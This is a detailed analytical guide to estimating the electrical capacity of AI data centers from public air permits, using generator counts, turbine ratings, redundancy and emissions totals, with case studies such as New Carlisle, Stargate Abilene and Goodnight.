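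The NOx total would not have supported the same estimate. Divided by the same amount of fuel, 499 tons is about 0.004 pounds per MMBtu, less than a quarter of the strictest limit in EPA's January rule. The applications must therefore assume very clean exhaust, much less operation than the greenhouse gas figure implies, or some of both. Carbon dioxide is the better guide to how much fuel a plant may burn, because exhaust treatment can remove most of the NOx but leaves the carbon dioxide.

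Separate ownership can also split a filing. In Covington, Georgia, where the state stopped work on unpermitted generators, one company applied for 37 diesel backup generators and another for 33 gas generators that would serve the same data center. Local groups want a single major permit for both. North Carolina regulators approved two permits for a $10 billion data center in August 2026 over similar objections, Rives reports. At sites like Covington, an analyst should link the two files but count their capacities separately, because the diesel generators back up the main supply rather than add to it.

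### Confidential applications

A permit application can reveal little about a plant's equipment even when anyone can download it. In March 2025, Fundamental Data, a company with almost no public history, applied to build the gas-fired Ridgeline power plant near Davis, in Tucker County, West Virginia. It blacked out much of the equipment information in the public version as a trade secret. The state accepted the confidentiality claim and issued the permit that August.

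This kind of redaction prevents the most direct estimate, which multiplies the number of generators by their capacity. Adams Fork, also in West Virginia, withheld only its engines' model number, so anyone could still count the engines and convert their horsepower to megawatts. Without the count or the rating, an analyst has to work backward from the emissions. Emissions are harder to redact because the Clean Air Act does not let companies keep emission data secret, and West Virginia law also keeps the types and amounts of pollutants public.

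Estimating a plant's power output from its NOx limit alone gives a very wide range. Suppose a redacted permit allows a gas plant 100 tons of NOx a year. Its turbines could run all year at about 26 MW if they emit 25 ppm of NOx, or at about 134 MW if they emit 5 ppm. A permit often states the concentration limit or the type of exhaust treatment, and either one narrows the range. An annual fuel limit or carbon dioxide total is more useful, because neither depends on how well the exhaust treatment works.

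Other agencies may hold information the air agency withheld. A gas pipeline filing can give the maximum daily fuel delivery, and a building permit may show the turbine foundations. Fuel tank capacity also helps, though it reflects both the plant's size and how long it could run on stored fuel. Anyone who thinks a redaction covers emission data can challenge it with the air agency, and should ask specifically for the inputs to the emission calculations.

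### Fuel cells

Fuel cells are less visible in air permits because they make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They still release carbon dioxide but produce very little NOx, the pollutant that usually determines what kind of permit a gas plant needs. Project Jupiter's developers have since turned to fuel cells, and Thomas reports that Oracle and OpenAI plan to install 2.45 GW of them, made by Bloom Energy. The fuel cells are part of a changed plan for the same campus, and adding their capacity to the 2.8 GW in the turbine applications would nearly double the site's estimated size.

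Bloom's fuel cell data sheets list NOx emissions of about 0.002 pounds per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 2.45 GW running all year would emit roughly 20 tons, compared with the 499 tons in the turbine applications. Someone used to turbine permits would think a plant emitting 20 tons was tiny. Carbon monoxide could determine the permit type instead. Some air agencies, including the one for the Los Angeles area, exempt fuel cells from permits altogether.

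If a fuel cell plant has a permit, the number of modules and their rating are as useful as they would be for turbines. Without a permit, gas supply is probably the best place to look, since a fuel cell plant of this size needs a large pipeline. New Mexico blocked Project Jupiter's pipeline, which was the public sign that the project was in trouble, and Thomas now expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

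### Building before the permit

Analysts have so far been able to assume that a major source received its permit before construction began, at least where the owner obeyed the law. EPA's proposal *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (May 2026) would weaken that assumption by letting developers build some parts of a site that emit nothing before they receive a major permit. EPA's announcement gives certain cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures as examples. Developers would still need the permit before installing the turbines or generators.

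EPA argues that the current definition slows down work that poses no risk to health or the environment. Eleven environmental groups, including the Southern Environmental Law Center, objected in comments published by Earthjustice that construction could begin without full consideration of a project's effects on health and nearby communities. A developer that has paid for foundations also has more to lose if the agency refuses the permit or demands different equipment, which creates pressure to approve the original plan.

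The comment period closed on June 29, 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). As of mid-October, the EPA had not issued a final rule, so the existing restrictions still applied.

If EPA adopts the proposal, satellite images will sometimes show a power plant under construction before it has a permit. Rows of identical pads could give an early count of the machines, and the pads' size and spacing might narrow down the model. But the developer could change suppliers, leave some pads empty or fail to get the permit, so until the application appears, the pad count is only evidence of what the developer plans to install.

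## Estimating power from backup generators

Most data centers buy their electricity from the grid, so backup generators are often the only large machines in their air permits. The generators' combined capacity can show how big a site is, because owners have traditionally installed enough of them to run every server through an outage. The method works well where owners still do this, but at some of the largest AI sites it gives an estimate several times too low.

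### The calculation

1. Count the generators that back up the servers and their cooling.
2. Multiply the count by each generator's electrical rating.
3. Subtract the capacity of the spare generators.
4. Read the result as facility power, because the generators have to run the cooling as well as the servers.

Suppose a permit lists 42 generators of 2.5 MW each, and the file shows that two are spares. The other 40 can supply 100 MW of facility power.

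The count should leave out fire pumps and any generators for offices, lighting or water treatment. Some permits list these separately. In January 2025, Indiana issued a permit for part of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, which runs AI chips for Anthropic. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) lists 234 "critical" generators of 2,750 kW each, nine "house" generators of 750 kW each, and five "ancillary" generators for water treatment and for the administration, logistics and security buildings. The critical generators total 643.5 MW and the other 14 total 10.8 MW, so including them at their own ratings would raise the estimate by less than 2%. Multiplying all 248 generators by 2,750 kW would give 682 MW, which is 6% more than the critical generators' total.

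If a permit doesn't label its generators, the rating is the best clue to what each one does. Exhaust treatment can also help. At New Carlisle, for example, only the critical generators have SCR and particulate filters. Barnes uses "prime generators" for the backup units that run the servers, but "prime power" for engines or turbines that serve as a main supply.

Some diesel generators are a site's main power source rather than backup. Amazon is building a 21-building AI campus in North Carolina with 649 diesel generators, but the utility Duke Energy will use 57 of them to power the site for less than a year, until a grid connection is ready, according to S&P Global. The North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality (2026) gave Duke a separate permit, which requires its engines to supply only Amazon's facility. The other 592 generators come to about 28 per building. That is about the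 same as in the New Carlisle permit, so Amazon may be using a similar design at both sites.

Backup generators can also burn gas. Amazon got approval in July 2025 for 72 critical diesel generators at a data center in Falls Township, Pennsylvania. In April 2026 it applied for 280 more, all gas-fired, according to Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental regulator. Searching the permit files only for diesel engines would miss most of the backup capacity.

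The count also has to cover every phase of the project. Google first requested 34 generators for its data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and has since requested 228 more (Green, 2026, *Google says it needs more emergency generators*). The first request therefore covered only 13% of the generators now planned or installed.

### How redundancy changes the answer

The average backup generator at a Virginia data center has a capacity of 2.5 MW, according to Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*. A building that needs 50 MW would need 20 generators of that size, so N is 20. It would have 21 with N+1 and 22 with N+2. Some owners install a complete second set, an arrangement called 2N, which would bring the total to 40.

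An analyst has to work backward from the number of generators to the building's power demand. A building with 40 generators could need 95 MW if the arrangement is N+2, but only 50 MW if it is 2N.

The number of spare generators a site needs also depends on which servers each spare can power. Engineers often divide a data center into electrical blocks, each with its own generators and servers. If the blocks aren't connected, a spare in one block can't power another, so every block needs its own spare. The table shows the effect on a site with 100 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 250 MW of nameplate capacity.

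| Arrangement | Spares | Largest load |
|---|---|---|
| N+2 for the whole site | 2 | 245 MW |
| N+2 for each of 5 buildings | 10 | 225 MW |
| N+2 for each of 10 buildings | 20 | 200 MW |
| N+1 for each of 25 blocks of four generators | 25 | 187.5 MW |
| 2N | 50 | 125 MW |

These are upper limits because generators come in whole numbers. A block that draws 5.5 MW needs three 2.5 MW generators before any spares, the same as a block that draws 7.5 MW. In small blocks, this rounding can add as much unused capacity as the spares do.

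The permit file may show which arrangement the owner chose. A site plan can show generators in equal groups, and the unit numbers may restart at each building. The emission calculations are sometimes based on the generators sharing the load at well below full output, which suggests some are spares. Without such evidence, a range of 75% to 98% of nameplate capacity covers every arrangement in the table except 2N.

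Official descriptions may be too vague to narrow this range. Virginia's regulator referred to two to three levels of redundancy in guidance from January 2025, according to Blue Virginia (2026), a political news site. That could mean two or three spare generators, or two or three complete sets.

### Vantage VA2: two estimates from one permit

The data center VA2 in Sterling, Virginia, which belongs to the developer Vantage, is a useful test because its permit covers both a backup fleet and an onsite power plant. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026) lists the equipment:

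| Equipment | Number | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 40 | 2,750 kW | 110 MW |
| Black-start diesel generators | 2 | 2,750 kW | 5.5 MW |
| Gas turbines | 8 | 16.5 MW | 132 MW |

The black-start generators are the same model as the emergency ones, but they don't belong in the count because they are used to start the turbines when there is no other power. The diesel ratings are in electrical kilowatts ("ekW"), so they need no conversion from horsepower.

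The 40 emergency generators have a combined nameplate capacity of 110 MW. They could carry 104.5 MW with two spares for the whole site, 82.5 MW with one spare in every block of four, or 55 MW with full duplication (2N). The permit data don't show which arrangement Vantage uses, so the diesel generators alone suggest a load of roughly 80 to 105 MW, with 55 MW possible but less likely.

The gas plant's capacity suggests a similar load. The plant has been the site's main source of power since April 2024, so it needs spare turbines for maintenance and breakdowns. With two spares it could deliver 99 MW, and with three, 82.5 MW. Adding the turbines to the diesel generators would count the same servers twice and give 242 MW, more than double the likely load.

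The turbines' operating hours narrow the range a little further. In 2025 they ran for a combined 47,768 hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 5.5 turbines running at a time, which could produce at most about 90 MW. Their average output was probably lower, because onsite turbines often run below full power so that the others can take over if one fails.

An average of up to 90 MW is compatible with a peak of 80 to 105 MW and makes 2N less likely. If the peak load were only 55 MW, the running turbines would have averaged at most about 61% of their capacity, even if the data center had drawn its peak load all year. That is possible but would waste a lot of fuel.

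Vantage plans to shut down the turbines once the local utility, Dominion, can supply the site from the grid. The diesel generators will then be the main evidence of the site's size in its air permit. For VA2, at least, size estimates from the generators and from the power plant are about the same.

### New Carlisle: an AI campus with full backup

New Carlisle is a much larger test, and its chips are known to be for AI. The January 2025 permit covers the northern part of the campus, which has nine buildings according to the data vendor Baxtel. Its 234 critical generators average 26 per building, or 71.5 MW. Each building's generators could carry 68.75 MW with one spare, or 66 MW with two. The nine house generators also suggest that there are nine buildings.

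Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings have 398 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, that is about 68 MW of facility power per building, almost exactly the figure estimated from the generator count. This match is weak evidence, because Epoch AI used the air permits to make its estimate.

The chip count is a more independent check. In October 2025 the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI matches those chips to the first seven buildings. If one generator per building is a spare, the rest could support about 481 MW of facility power, or 401 MW of IT power. That is about 800 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Using the overhead Epoch AI assumes for servers without Nvidia chips, that leaves about 460 watts for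 the chip alone.

That figure is reasonable for a chip with about 60% of the computing capacity of an H100, which draws up to 700 watts. If the generators covered only half of the site's peak load, each Trainium2 would draw about 920 watts, more than an H100. The generators therefore seem to cover all or nearly all of the load, though this check depends on a rounded number of chips and an assumed overhead.

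The first permit would still have been a poor guide to the size of the whole campus. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists three groups of generators, with totals of 654 MW, 654.3 MW and a planned 1,124.5 MW. These totals include the small house and ancillary units. The first two are nearly identical, which suggests that Amazon repeated the nine-building design. The third is for 14 more buildings, and its capacity comes from a social media post. Amazon broadly confirmed the post's generator count, telling ABC57 in *The Real Story* that it had applied for 911 in all, compared with the post's 909.

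The three groups total about 2.4 GW. Epoch AI, again relying partly on the permits, projects 2.3 GW of facility power for the finished campus. An analyst who stopped at the January 2025 permit would have found little more than a quarter of that power.

Later changes to a permit can be much smaller. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) covers Amazon's request to add two generators and modify existing ones under its second New Carlisle permit, which the state issued in May 2025. The added generators may be the two that Amazon told ABC57 it had installed without permit coverage because of an administrative error. If so, they were already on the site, and the new filing is not evidence that the number of servers has grown.

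### Why some AI sites have less backup

The largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity far below their peak power. Epoch AI doesn't explain why, but there are several likely reasons.

The simplest reason an owner might not back up the whole data center is that training an AI model can pause. A training run regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint and can restart from it after an outage. If it saves once an hour, a power cut wastes half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. For training, the loss of computations in progress that Barnes describes may therefore be small enough to accept. An owner might then back up only the storage, the network and enough cooling to shut the servers down safely.

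This is harder to accept at a site that answers users' questions, because an outage interrupts the service immediately. The owner can limit the disruption by sending requests to another data center, if one has room. A cloud company may also have promised its customers a certain level of reliability. Amazon's large cloud business may be one reason that New Carlisle has so many generators, even though a single AI company uses the chips. A building with full backup is easier to reuse for other customers.

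Batteries can replace some of the diesel generators. Data centers have long used batteries to cover the seconds before the generators start, but a larger set can power the servers through a longer outage. A Virginia lawmaker introduced a bill in 2026 that would have made batteries the first choice for backup, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*. Batteries emit nothing, so an air permit normally won't list them. A site that switched from diesel to batteries would therefore look smaller in its air permit, even with the same number of servers.

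Onsite power plants also reduce the need for diesel generators. A plant with spare turbines can keep running when one fails, and once the site has a grid connection, the turbines can serve as its backup. Cleanview found that developers had announced 92% of the projects in its survey of onsite power, representing about 82 GW, since the start of 2025, so AI sites with few diesel generators will probably become more common. VA2 is an exception, because Vantage also installed enough diesel generators there to back up most or all of the load.

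Stargate Abilene shows how large the error can be. Even if all 80 generators in its filings are for backup and each has a capacity of 3 MW, the top of Barnes's range for large units, they total only 240 MW. That is a fifth of the 1.2 GW its developers were advertising.

The evidence for Abilene's size is strong and doesn't depend on its diesel generators. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's power, including direct reports and estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW per building. At Epoch AI's preferred figure of 147 MW, the 80 generators could run fewer than two buildings. Adding the 360 MW of gas turbines from the first permits would bring the total to 600 MW, half of the campus's power.

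For a new AI site, the generator total minus spares is therefore safest to use as a lower limit on the planned load, and as a full estimate only if other evidence agrees. A quick check is to divide the total by the number of buildings. Each building on a typical Virginia campus needs 60 to 90 MW, according to *Data Center Siting & Transparency* by Beall, Bolthouse and colleagues. New Carlisle's 71.5 MW of generators per building fits that range. If a large AI building had only 10 or 20 MW of backup, most of its servers would almost certainly be without backup power in an outage.

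### Virginia's generator totals

Virginia has the world's largest data center market, and several groups have added up its backup generators. Their totals differ:

- There were about 9,000 in the state in December 2025, including about 4,700 in Loudoun County, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*.
- Sierra Club counted about 10,500 in a survey of permits. The survey has no date, but the group was still using the figure in 2026. It has applied the number both to the whole state and to Northern Virginia alone.
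- Beall and colleagues put the number at about 13,000, based on the state's permit list as of June 1, 2026.

The groups may have counted differently, so the 4,000-generator difference between these figures can't be used to measure growth over the six months. The number will probably keep rising, since developers rushed to apply before stricter rules took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

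Estimates of capacity vary even more. Blue Virginia reports more than 11 GW for over 4,000 generators in Northern Virginia. That count must be older or narrower than the others, since Loudoun County alone had about 4,700. The Sierra Club reports nearly 27 GW for the 10,500 generators it counted. At the same average size, 13,000 generators would have a capacity of about 33 GW.

All but the lowest of these totals far exceed the load the generators protect. Beall and colleagues put the operating capacity of Virginia's data centers at just over 10 GW. If that figure covers only IT equipment, a peak PUE of 1.4 would raise it to about 14 GW of facility power. Even if every site had twice the generator capacity it needed, the total would be only 28 GW, so some of the permitted generators must belong to buildings that are unfinished or only partly full.

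The totals also cover every kind of data center. Many of the sites on Virginia DEQ's list have little to do with AI, and the oldest permit dates from 2000, long before the AI boom. Amazon and Microsoft, which have many entries, use their data centers for both AI and ordinary cloud work. The list doesn't separate the two, so a statewide total can't show how many AI chips Virginia has.

Permitted emissions are also a poor guide to how much generators run. Damian Pitt of Virginia Commonwealth University, who studied the generators, told Canary Media that Virginia's data centers are allowed to emit 10 to 20 times as much as they currently do. Federal rules allow an emergency generator up to 100 hours of maintenance and testing a year and set no limit on its hours in a real emergency. Amazon says its generators at New Carlisle run for about ten hours a year.

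VA2 used much more of its allowance because its turbines run all the time. In 2025 the site emitted 44.7 tons of NOx, or 47% of its limit, according to Virginia DEQ. The 42 diesel generators contributed 17.7 tons, which is about 21 hours of operation each if they each emit about 40 pounds an hour. Virginia DEQ says data centers typically emit much less than their permits allow because they build a lot of spare generating capacity.

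Owners test backup generators on a schedule, whether the building is full of working chips or nearly empty, so even a perfect record of a generator's hours would not show how busy the servers were.

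## Estimating power from onsite turbines and engines

An onsite power plant makes electricity that the data center uses every day, so its permit can be better evidence of the site's load than a list of backup generators. The plant's nameplate capacity still needs correcting, because owners install more machines than they run at once, turbines lose power in hot weather and at altitude, and the plant may supply only a few of the campus's buildings.

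### The calculation

1. List every turbine and engine by model and find its electrical rating.
2. Add the ratings to get the nameplate capacity.
3. Reduce the total for heat and altitude, unless the ratings already allow for them.
4. Subtract the spare machines.
5. Decide whether the plant carries all of the load, part of it, or only runs in outages.
6. Add any grid supply that the campus uses at the same time.

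Suppose a permit lists 12 turbines of 40 MW, or 480 MW in total. If heat and altitude cut each to 34 MW and two are spares, the other ten can deliver 340 MW. With another 100 MW from the grid, the campus could use up to 440 MW. If the turbines only run when the grid fails, adding their capacity to the grid supply would count the same servers twice.

### Finding the rating

Permits often name a turbine's model without giving its output. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for Stargate Abilene gives the megawatts of all 62 diesel generators but not of the ten gas turbines. It lists five as "Titan 350" and five as "GE LM2500".

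The name "LM2500" is ambiguous because it covers turbines from about 23 MW for older versions to about 35 MW for newer ones, so five could total anywhere from 115 MW to 175 MW. Thomas reports that the developer, Crusoe, ordered 29 units of a recent version, the LM2500XPRESS, with a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, or about 34 MW each. This suggests that the five turbines total about 170 MW. Cleanview puts the Titan turbines at 180 MW, which brings the total to about 350 MW, close to the 360 MW usually reported for the plant.

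The orders are less useful for counting machines. The draft permit covers only five GE turbines, so most of the 29 ordered must be for a later phase or another site.

Engines of the same general type can also differ in size. In November 2026 Texas approved a plant for Stargate Frontier, a campus Vantage is developing for OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that the permit allows 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW and replaces an earlier permit for 210 engines totaling 709 MW. Average engine size rose from 3.4 MW to 4.2 MW. Multiplying the new count by the old average would give about 2,090 MW, almost 500 MW too low.

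The last check is whether a rating is gross or net. Gross output includes the power, typically a few percent, that the plant itself uses for pumps, fans and fuel compressors.

### Heat and altitude

A gas turbine makes less power in hot weather and at high altitude because the air is less dense, so the turbine takes in less air by mass. Manufacturers normally quote output at 15°C (59°F) and sea level. As a rule of thumb, a simple turbine loses about 0.7% of its output for each degree Celsius above 15°C and 3.5% for each 1,000 feet of altitude. This reduction is called derating. Piston engines lose less, and many hold their full rating on all but the hottest days.

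The permit file can supply the altitude. For Abilene, a building plan gives a floor level of 1,760 feet. The plan is in the application papers filed with Meszaros (2025), *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, a letter from Crusoe's air quality consultant. At that altitude the turbines would lose about 6% of their output, and on a 38°C (100°F) afternoon they would lose another 16%. A plant rated at 360 MW would then deliver about 285 MW.

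That estimate may correct for altitude twice. The 180 MW for the Titan turbines works out to 36 MW each, slightly below the manufacturer's standard rating of about 38 MW, so it may already be adjusted for the site's altitude. In that case only the heat correction applies, and the plant would deliver about 300 MW. Equipment that cools the incoming air can recover much of the power lost to heat, and a permit application may mention it because some types use a lot of water.

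The hot-day figure matters most for estimating a data center's size, because the cooling also draws the most power on those days.

### Spare machines

The number of spares a plant needs depends on how often each machine is available and how much interruption the owner will accept. The table shows the arithmetic for 20 identical turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently.

| Spares | Turbines needed for the load | Hours a year with too few turbines |
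|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 660 |
| 3 | 17 | 140 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |

To keep shortfalls to about three hours a year or less, a site would therefore need five spares, a quarter of its capacity. If each turbine were available only 90% of the time, the site would need seven. These figures are illustrative, and real failures are not fully independent, since a break in the gas supply would stop every turbine at once.

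Plants with hundreds of small engines need proportionally fewer spares because the number out of service stays close to the average. By the same arithmetic, a plant with 813 engines would need about 62 spares, or 8% of its capacity. An analyst should therefore subtract a larger share for a plant with 20 turbines than for one with hundreds of small engines.

The owner may also use other equipment as backup instead of spare turbines. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models an off-grid gas plant with diesel generators as backup. If a permit lists a large diesel fleet alongside the turbines, most of the turbine capacity may be available for the normal load. A grid connection can also provide backup.

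### Rapid swings in power

AI training makes it harder to match a power plant to its load because thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues report that the power draw of a single node, a server with eight chips, can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that the nodes in a training run change together. The demand is nearly flat when averaged over an hour.

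The combined swings can be as large as the output of a small turbine. A facility with 100,000 chips has 12,500 nodes, so if each node's power draw dropped by 2 kW, the load would fall by 25 MW almost instantly. A turbine takes seconds to adjust its fuel. Until it does, it speeds up or slows down, which disturbs the voltage and frequency of the supply and can trip equipment.

Batteries can absorb these swings because they respond within milliseconds. The owner can also run extra turbines at partial load, so that each takes a smaller share of every swing. Another option is to install load banks, which turn surplus electricity into heat. The site drawing in the Abilene file shows seven load banks and a space for a future battery, although operators also use load banks to test generators. Batteries don't generate electricity, so an analyst shouldn't add their megawatts to the plant's capacity.

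In the same study, nodes average 7.3 kW during training and reach a maximum of 8.5 kW. The power supply for 100,000 chips has to cover that maximum, plus cooling on one of the hottest days and a 5% contingency, for a total of about 131 MW. Average use would be at most 82% of that capacity, and a smaller share if the owner adds spare turbines.

An analyst who knows a plant's actual fuel use can apply this ratio in reverse to estimate the design load. If fuel use implies an average output of 100 MW at a training site, the design load is probably at least 120 MW.

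### When a filing gives only emissions

Some filings hide the equipment but give the annual greenhouse gas emissions, which show how much gas the plant could burn, as at Project Jupiter. Converting the fuel into megawatts takes the heat rate, the fuel energy a generator burns for each unit of electricity it makes:

Capacity in MW = short tons per year × 2,000 ÷ 117 ÷ heat rate ÷ hours per year

A short ton is 2,000 pounds, and burning one MMBtu of natural gas emits 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. The heat rate is in MMBtu per megawatt-hour (MWh).

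The estimate depends heavily on the type of plant. A simple-cycle plant wastes the turbine's hot exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine and so needs less fuel for the same output. One TCEQ permit describes combined-cycle units that burn 3,758 MMBtu an hour and are rated at 620.1 MW, a heat rate of about 6.1 MMBtu per MWh. The other heat rates in this table are typical values, and every row assumes full output all year.

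| Plant type | Heat rate (MMBtu/MWh) | Capacity per million short tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle | 6.1 | 320 MW |
| Large piston engines | 8.5 | 230 MW |
| Modern simple-cycle turbines | 9.4 | 208 MW |
| Small or old simple-cycle turbines | 11 | 177 MW |

Abilene is a useful test because its capacity is known to be 360 MW. Floodlight reports that the site's turbines and diesel generators may emit just over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. At 208 MW per million tons, the estimate is about 330 MW, 8% too low.

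The estimate is much less certain when the equipment is unknown. Pacifico's GW Ranch, a planned power complex in Pecos County, Texas, has a permit for up to 33 million tons a year. That could mean about 6.9 GW of modern simple-cycle turbines or 10.6 GW of combined-cycle plant. Both figures would be higher if the permit assumed the machines run for only part of the year.

Three smaller errors are easy to make:

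- **Metric tons.** American permits normally use short tons, which are 9% lighter than metric tons, but news reports often write only "tons".
- **The wrong heat rate.** Manufacturers often leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor, which makes their heat rates about 10% lower. The figure of 117 pounds goes with the higher rate.
- **Unburned methane.** Piston engines let some of their fuel escape, and methane counts heavily toward a greenhouse gas total. Treating the whole total as carbon dioxide overstates the fuel burned.

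If the file gives each turbine's hourly fuel intake, it is better to divide that by the heat rate, because this avoids guessing the hours and the emission factor.

### Goodnight: a check on the permit's assumptions

Goodnight is a six-building campus that Crusoe is developing for Google in Armstrong County, Texas. In January 2026 Crusoe applied to build a 933 MW gas plant there with 20 turbines. The plant could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026).

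With both the emissions and the capacity, an analyst can solve for the heat rate:

- 933 MW for 8,760 hours is 8.17 million MWh.
- 4.5 million short tons is 4.08 million metric tons, or 0.5 metric tons per MWh.
- At 117 pounds per MMBtu, the plant would burn 76.9 million MMBtu a year.
- Dividing the fuel by the electricity gives a heat rate of 9.4 MMBtu per MWh.

This is consistent with modern simple-cycle turbines running at almost full output all year. A combined-cycle plant of the same size would emit about 2.9 million tons. The equipment list supports this. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* identifies the turbines as two companies' versions of the LM6000, a General Electric design based on a jet engine. It also quotes the application's statement that the turbines are meant to run "at full load at all times".

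The heat rate also suggests that the calculation covers all 20 turbines. If Crusoe had left out three spares, the other 17 would need a heat rate of about 11, which is too high for this model. An analyst therefore can't tell from the emissions how many turbines are spares. To confirm that all 20 are included, an analyst should check the application for each turbine's hourly fuel intake, the hours assumed, the air temperature and the emission factor.

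The 933 MW is probably the sum of the turbines' standard ratings. Seven of the turbines are a model called the DT46. If the 46 is the model's rating in megawatts, the other 13 average exactly 47 MW. The site is more than 3,000 feet above sea level, where turbines lose about 11% of their output, so the plant might deliver only about 830 MW even in mild weather.

### What the Goodnight plant would power

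According to Cleanview, the application describes a plan in which the grid supplies Buildings 1 to 4, while the turbines supply Buildings 5 and 6 and back up Building 4. That is hard to reconcile with the plant's size. Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, estimates that the campus has about 1 GW of IT power, which is about 1.2 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's usual ratio for Google. Split evenly among the six buildings, that is about 200 MW each, so Buildings 5 and 6 would need about 400 MW. This is less than half of what the turbines could produce, and the plant would have no grid connection to sell the rest through.

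Trinetti reports that the state has approved 525 MW of grid load for the campus, enough for fewer than three buildings. The remaining 675 MW or so would most likely come from the gas plant. Generating that much at the site's altitude would take 17 turbines, leaving three as spares. On a very hot day it could take all 20, unless the plant cools its intake air.

If three of the permitted turbines are spares, the other seventeen deliver 705 MW at about 41.5 MW each. Adding the grid's 525 MW gives 1.23 GW, almost the same as the 1.2 GW estimated from the IT power. The published figures don't confirm the three spares, so the match is only weak support for the estimate, but it does suggest that the turbines would supply more than Buildings 5 and 6.

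Goodnight also has 173 diesel generators totaling 519 MW, close to its approved grid load. This match may be deliberate. Trinetti reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can order the campus to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes, and the generators could then supply almost all of that load. Cleanview places the site on a different grid, the Southwest Power Pool, but Trinetti's account is probably more accurate because the ERCOT condition comes from the state's later approval of the grid load.

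Counting every power source would greatly inflate the estimate. The turbines, diesel generators, grid supply, 265 MW wind farm and roughly 1 GW of planned batteries total more than 3.2 GW, but the diesel generators and batteries support the same servers as the main supply, and the wind farm's output is only credited against the grid power on paper.

The gas plant may also change. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed an agreement to buy the plant's power. In September 2026, Trinetti described the plant as still a proposal, with its permit and water supply unresolved.

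### Plants much smaller than their campus

Stargate Abilene has the opposite problem, because its 360 MW plant supplies only part of the campus. The site drawing shows that the GE turbines feed Building 1 and the Titan turbines feed Building 2.

Each building would therefore have about 180 MW of turbines for a load that Epoch AI estimates at 147 MW. In mild weather, four of its five turbines could supply about 144 MW, leaving one spare. On a hot afternoon, the two buildings would need nearly all the power the plant could deliver. The plant's size fits two buildings well in both conditions.

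The drawing also shows that a plan can't replace the permit's equipment table. It labels the GE and Titan turbines as sets of six, or 12 in total, but the draft permit lists only 10.

The purpose of the turbines is less clear. The permit allows continuous use, and its emissions limit is high enough for the turbines to run at close to full output all year. But Crusoe told Floodlight that it will use them only for backup, which is possible because the site drawing includes a connection to the utility. Crusoe first installed the turbines to supply power until the full grid connection was ready, so their role may have changed as more grid power arrived. Either way, the turbines would not indicate the size of the other buildings.

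Counting the planned expansion could turn an underestimate of the campus's power into an overestimate. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a second phase of 1,398 MW, which would bring the total to about 1,760 MW. That is well above the 1.2 GW the developers advertised for the campus, so an analyst would have to find out whether the extra turbines would supply new buildings, serve as spares or replace grid power.

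Meta's data center in El Paso has a similar gap, with 366 MW of small generators for a planned campus of about 1 GW. Subtracting 8% for spares leaves about 340 MW, roughly a third of what the campus would need. Thomas reports that the generators will serve only the data center for their first five years and may then connect to the local utility's grid. The permit therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the size of an early phase, but not of the finished campus.

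According to Thomas, the first permit for Stargate Frontier covered less than half of the power the campus needed, which implies a need of more than 1,418 MW. The new permit is for 2,582 MW, which leaves room for many spares, a larger campus or both.

### Emissions totals are ceilings

News organizations and campaign groups have used permits to add up the potential emissions of many data centers. Futurism reports that WIRED reviewed the permits for 11 campuses in 2026 and found that together they could emit 129 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than Morocco does. Developers reply that a permit sets a ceiling and that actual emissions will be lower. They are probably right, since plants have spare turbines and rarely run at full output all year. If Crusoe uses the Abilene turbines only for backup, they will emit a small fraction of the limit.

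This matters less for estimating size than it does for the climate, because the ceiling usually reflects the capacity the owner wants to install, even if the machines seldom run. At 208 MW per million tons, WIRED's total is equivalent to about 27 GW of modern simple-cycle turbines. This estimate covers permitted or proposed equipment, and the computing load would be smaller wherever the plants have spares.

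Project Matador, in the Texas panhandle, is the largest campus in the review and shows why each total needs checking. It has a permit for 6 GW of gas power and projected emissions of more than 40 million tons a year. Converting the tonnage alone would give more than 8 GW of simple-cycle turbines. The two figures together imply a heat rate of at least 13 MMBtu per MWh, much worse than even an old simple-cycle turbine. The emissions may include planned capacity beyond the 6 GW, or the applicant may have used very cautious assumptions.

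Totals can also mix projects at different stages. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Environmental Integrity Project counted 32 planned gas plants for data centers in Texas that could together emit more than 287 million tons a year. That would correspond to about 60 GW of simple-cycle turbines, but the total includes applications and draft permits. By Thomas's count, Texas data centers had final permits for only about 26 GW of onsite gas power by late November 2026.

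## Converting megawatts into AI chips

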